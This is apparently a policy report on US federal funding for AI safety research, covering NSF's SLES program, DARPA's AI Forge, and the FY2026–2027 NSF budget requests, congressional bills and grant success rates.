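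Other parts directly continue SLES research. DARPA asks for models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for help. It also asks for systems that correct an agent while it is running, similar to the runtime supervisors that Princeton and Illinois are building for robots.

SLES gave its larger projects up to $1.5 million over up to four years. AI Forge set the same maximum for its first cycle, but each project lasts 12 months, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one five-page proposal per cycle. Selected teams present at a "Pitch Day," and a governing council picks the winners. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Teams get access to frontier models and computing power that few universities can afford. By August 2026, 129 institutions had joined, but no project had started.

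A year is enough to test a way of tracing an agent's mistakes, but short for developing a new theory of safety. The one-proposal limit also forces a university with several strong groups to choose among them before any outside expert has read their work.

### Continuity or narrower aims

People who work on advanced AI have reason to see continuity, or even progress. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the AI policy think tank IAPS, called the Action Plan's research agenda "great to see" and asked the government to add neglected subjects such as interactions among several AI agents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* placed the same agenda "at the heart" of the plan. A call for university teams, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, appeared on LessWrong, the forum that had carried the news of SLES. The argument for public funding has not changed much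 either. Alur and colleagues argued that companies neglect safety because it is hard to profit from, and DARPA says companies neglect its military problems for the same reason.

NSF named fairness, ethics and civil rights among the subjects of its research in 2023, but its 2027 request omits all three from its AI research topics. NSF also canceled grants on medical bias and deepfakes, so more than the wording changed. AI Forge still includes accountability, but there it means giving military and intelligence operators records they can use to trace a failure. In TRAILS, accountability also covers the people an AI system affects.

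The narrowing is only partial. TRAILS still has its award, and NSF still says it funds research on the social effects of AI. Technical safety research appears to have kept its official support and gained a military sponsor, while fairness research has lost much of its support. A researcher could fairly easily use the new vocabulary to describe a project on why the triage model misses heart attacks, but would find it harder to describe one on why the model misses more emergencies among patients who speak little English.

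## What Congress and the White House propose to spend on this research

For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. The request would cut AI less deeply than most other fields, but still by about a third from its 2025 level. The House and Senate have both proposed much more for NSF, but Congress had not set the budget as of December 8, 2026.

### Requested, proposed, enacted and awarded

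People often confuse four amounts when discussing NSF's budget: the President's request, the House's proposal, the Senate's proposal, and the amount Congress enacts. NSF awards grants from the enacted amount, but sometimes does so late or doesn't award all of the money.

| Fiscal year | Requested | House proposal | Senate proposal | Enacted | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.90 billion | $7.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $8.75 billion | No total found |
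| 2027 | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.8 billion (draft) | Undecided on December 8 | Not yet known |

NSF sometimes gives its 2027 request as $4.86 billion. That figure includes $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, which the agency wants Congress to fund outside the yearly spending bills. Without the ship, the request is 55 percent below the 2026 budget. The request document also lists the $18.9 billion that Congress authorized for NSF in 2027 in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. An authorization permits spending but provides no money, and for 2026 Congress enacted about half of what it had authorized.

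NSF may not receive all the money Congress enacts. Congress enacted $9.06 billion for 2025, including $234 million for construction that it designated as emergency funding. President Trump decided the construction was not an emergency and canceled the money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That left NSF with $8.83 billion. The 2026 budget was 3.4 percent smaller than the amount enacted for 2025, but 0.9 percent smaller than the amount NSF could use.

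### The 2027 bills and the December deadline

On April 30, 2026, a House subcommittee took up a 2027 bill that would give NSF $7 billion, a 20 percent cut, as reported in FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The full Appropriations Committee later advanced the bill. According to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*, House Republicans wrote it without Democrats, while Senate appropriators have usually worked across party lines.

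The Senate committee published its first drafts, covering five spending bills, on November 12. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) described the result for NSF as a modest increase. The CJS bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), is labeled a draft "in preparation for markup," the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. No report of a committee vote has turned up. The draft's $8.8 billion is therefore a weaker commitment than the Senate's $9.0 billion for 2026, which the committee formally approved.

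NSF is running on a stopgap law that extends last year's spending through December 11. The House passed it 370 to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. With days left, the House and Senate disagreed about what should follow. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that Senate leaders wanted to combine an extension into early 2027 with a defense policy bill, a farm bill and other measures. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. If neither passed, agencies would face their fourth shutdown since Trump returned to office in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *As shutdown approaches, US House and Senate split* (2026).

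Another extension would keep NSF open without settling its budget for the year. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expected one lasting until February or March, and the White House had reportedly suggested March 31, halfway through the fiscal year (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Until then, NSF's program directors would have to plan grant competitions without knowing whether the final budget would be closer to the House's $7.0 billion or the Senate's $8.8 billion.

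### A larger share of a much smaller budget

The President's request is the only 2027 proposal with a published total for AI. It would have NSF spend $655.2 million on AI, down 32 percent from $965.2 million in 2025. Funding would fall 37 percent for quantum research, 40 percent for biotechnology, and 70 percent for advanced materials and manufacturing. NSF would also close its directorate for the social and behavioral sciences.

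AI's share would rise because the rest of NSF's research would shrink faster. In 2025, the AI total equaled 11.6 percent of the Research and Related Activities account:

965.2 ÷ 8,325.1 = 11.6 percent

Under the 2027 request, it would equal 19.2 percent:

655.2 ÷ 3,409.5 = 19.2 percent

AI's share of the research budget would grow by two-thirds, even though AI researchers would have $310 million less.

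The account totals in this calculation include STEM education, which NSF wants to move into the research account. In the 2026 law, Congress funded education separately and gave the research account $7.18 billion. The $3.41 billion request, which includes education, is about 52 percent lower than that figure. If education is included in both years, the cut is 58 percent.

CISE, the computing directorate that ran SLES, would lose far more than AI as a whole. Its budget would fall by 63 percent, from $932.7 million in 2025 to $346.3 million in 2027. NSF would cut the research infrastructure in that budget by less. The rest, including grants, would fall by 69 percent, from $797 million to about $250 million.

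NSF could spend more on AI than the whole budget of its computing directorate because the AI total counts work throughout the agency. A biologist's work training a model on protein data, a study of AI tutors in schools and a regional project on farm robots can all count toward it. NSF warns that the total overlaps with those for other topics, so adding them together could count some projects twice. A project on AI for quantum computing, for example, might appear under both AI and quantum computing.

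Even if CISE spent its entire 2027 budget on AI, $309 million, or 47 percent of NSF's AI total, would have to come from other parts of NSF. The same calculation for 2025 gives only $32 million. The actual amounts are higher because CISE also funds other kinds of computer science.

This matters for safety research because a growing share for AI could go mostly to people who use AI rather than people who study how it fails. In its 2027 plans, NSF emphasizes AI for scientific discovery, AI education, large data sets and automated laboratories. It lists the "interpretability, control and robustness" of AI among its research topics, but doesn't say how much it would spend on them, or on AI safety or trustworthy AI.

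### What a 7 percent success rate would mean

NSF expects the number of research proposals to fall slightly, from 32,200 in 2025 to 31,100 in 2027. The number of research grants would drop from an estimated 5,800 to 2,100, and the success rate would fall from 18 percent to 7 percent.

NSF plans to make each grant bigger, so the number of grants would fall faster than its funding. The average research grant would rise from about $192,000 to $219,000 a year and last slightly longer. Over its full term, a typical grant would be worth about $700,000, up from $577,000.

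NSF planned to make nine SLES awards a year, which at an 18 percent success rate would mean receiving about 50 proposals. At a 7 percent rate, NSF would fund only three or four of those 50. The actual rate for SLES may have been quite different, but a competition with three or four awards would have trouble covering robots, power grids and language models.

Low success rates may also hurt unusual projects, because a single skeptical reviewer is more likely to sink one when NSF can fund only one proposal in fifteen. NSF seems aware of the problem, since its new Metascience Unit would try "Golden Tickets" to fund riskier new ideas. That could help a few unusual projects, but it would not replace thousands of lost grants.

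### What senators have told NSF about AI

Senators could steer some of this money toward safety through report language. *Senate Report 119-44*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's 2025 report on the 2026 bill, contains several instructions on AI at NSF. In the firmest, the committee called for at least as much funding for AI research as in fiscal 2024, and for $30 million for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power they could not otherwise afford.

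In the instruction closest to safety, the committee only "encourages" NSF to fund research on making AI systems more transparent and easier to interpret, so that people can tell how a model reached a decision. The committee sets no amount. It suggests that NSF consider the subject for a pilot program that Congress authorized in an earlier law to support fast-moving research. NSF lists an authorization of about $1.06 billion for that pilot in fiscal 2025 and nothing for 2026 or 2027.

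Elsewhere in the report, the committee encouraged social scientists, ethicists and technical experts to develop practical guidelines for how organizations should use AI. TRAILS, the institute for trustworthy AI, does similar work. The committee placed the work on guidelines under the social sciences directorate, which the White House now wants to close.

The committee did not mention AI safety or trustworthy AI by name in its instructions to NSF. A program director could still cite the passage on interpretability to support some safety research, since the SLES call included efforts to inspect the internal logic of models. The passage would give less support to research on runtime supervisors, which do not depend on understanding the model.

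For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee has presented AI mainly as a matter of competition. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary from the committee's Republican members, describes the money for NSF as a way to keep the United States at the forefront of AI, quantum science and other fields. The overview in the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also lists AI among the fields that "enhance American competitiveness." Neither the summary nor the overview mentions AI safety, but this is weak evidence of what the committee wants, because appropriators put their detailed instructions to an agency in that agency's own section.

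### SLES after its last deadline

SLES received its last proposals in January 2024. NSF does not name the program in the summary tables or AI chapter of its 2027 request, and the Senate Appropriations Committee gave it no funding line or instructions in its 2025 report. Both documents came after proposals closed, so the omission is not surprising, but neither includes a plan to reopen the program.

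NSF does not appear to have a direct successor to SLES. In its AI chapter, NSF promises to keep supporting the National AI Research Institutes but does not announce a competition on end-to-end safety. AI Forge is the closest in subject, but for many SLES teams its one-year national security projects are a poor substitute.

A smaller budget for 2027 should not take money from current SLES projects, which NSF planned to fund in full at the start. The larger problem is that researchers who want to continue after their awards end will have to apply to other programs, possibly just as success rates fall. The Arizona State, Georgia Tech and Purdue awards all run until September 2027, the last month of the fiscal year.

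NSF could afford to reopen the program. At $10 million a year, SLES would take about 1.5 percent of the AI total in the President's request. It would be harder to fit into CISE, taking about 4 percent of the money left after infrastructure, compared with 1.3 percent in 2025. A program director would probably have much more room in the budget under the Senate draft.

Private donations could again make it easier for NSF to choose to fund safety research. NSF's budget tables include $40 million in donations for each of 2025, 2026 and 2027, eight times the $5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for SLES. The tables do not list the donors or the subjects they support. Under the President's request, NSF would shrink while donations stayed level, so a donor who offered to share the cost of a safety program might have more influence over the agency's agenda than Open Philanthropy had in 2023.

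### Grants that arrive late, or not at all

Everything above assumes that NSF spends what Congress gives it, which appropriators had reason to doubt in 2026. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts, reported growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend their funds. As evidence, it links to an October 2026 article in Chemical & Engineering News about NSF withholding $1 billion. That would be about 11 percent of NSF's 2026 budget if all the money came from that year.

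No count of NSF's 2026 awards has been found, so it is unclear how far the agency fell behind or whether AI research suffered more than other fields. NSF left the 2026 columns for proposals, awards and success rates blank in the budget request it published in April, halfway through the fiscal year.

NSF has two years to commit the money in its research account, so it can still award 2026 funds until the end of September 2027. But if a grant is delayed by several months, a team can lose a graduate student or an entire academic year. The enacted budgets for 2025 and 2026 are almost the same, so comparing them would not reveal even a large drop in the number of researchers receiving grants.

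To limit such delays, the Senate committee would require NSF to publish its funding calls on time, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation. This would help safety researchers, who cannot apply to a competition until NSF opens it. The committee also complained that the administration had ignored earlier limits on cutting individual directorates. If NSF obeyed such limits, they could keep CISE from taking an unusually large share of a cut.

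The committee also addressed overhead, the share of a grant that pays for a university's buildings, equipment and administration. Universities negotiate their overhead rates with the government. At a rate of 50 percent, a grant that provides $100,000 for a lab's research includes another $50,000 for the university. The White House budget office has proposed a new rule on federal grants, and the advocates fear it would lower these rates. The committee would have NSF keep the rates negotiated for 2024 but would not block the rule itself.

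House appropriators offered fewer protections. They did not object to closing the social sciences directorate, and they accepted NSF's plan to move STEM education into the research account. The final wording is therefore as uncertain as the final budget. Senate protections that appear only in report language would also be hard to enforce.

### The case for a smaller NSF and the case against it

NSF defends the administration's request as a "strategic alignment of resources in a constrained fiscal environment" and wants to concentrate on technologies such as AI and quantum computing. It also wants to attract more private money, citing nine regional innovation programs that started with $135 million from NSF and drew more than $1.5 billion in commitments from companies, nonprofits and local governments.

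This explains why NSF would protect AI more than materials science, but not why the whole agency should have $4 billion instead of $8.75 billion, since the request treats the tight budget as given. The private commitments are also weak evidence for safety research, because companies and states have obvious reasons to invest in a local semiconductor industry but less reason to pay for a theory of when a robot will fail.

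NSF makes a better argument for public spending in the same document. Citing the administration's own plans, it writes that fundamental research helps AI serve "broad public interests rather than being driven solely by near-term market forces." That argument applies well to safety research, but it is hard to reconcile with a 63 percent cut to the directorate that has funded much of that research.

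The appropriators who rejected the 2026 request mainly cited competition with other countries. In its summary of the final 2026 bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee called the proposed 57 percent cut "ludicrous" and warned that it would return NSF to its fiscal 2000 budget while competitors were investing more. The comparison with 2000 does not appear to adjust for inflation, and adjusting would make the cut look deeper. NSF's tables go back only to 2008, and Congress has given the agency at least $6.1 billion in every year since then.

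Senators also objected to concentrating on a few technologies. In its 2025 report, the Senate Appropriations Committee reminded the agency that NSF's newer directorate for turning research into products depends on basic research in other fields. SLES supports this point, because its teams relied on decades of work in control theory, statistics and formal verification, much of which began outside AI.

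House appropriators took a middle position, proposing $7 billion for NSF in both years. That would avoid most of the President's cut but still take about $1.75 billion from NSF's 2026 budget. If NSF cut CISE's 2025 budget by the same percentage, CISE would have about $750 million, more than twice what the President requested but about $190 million less than in 2025.
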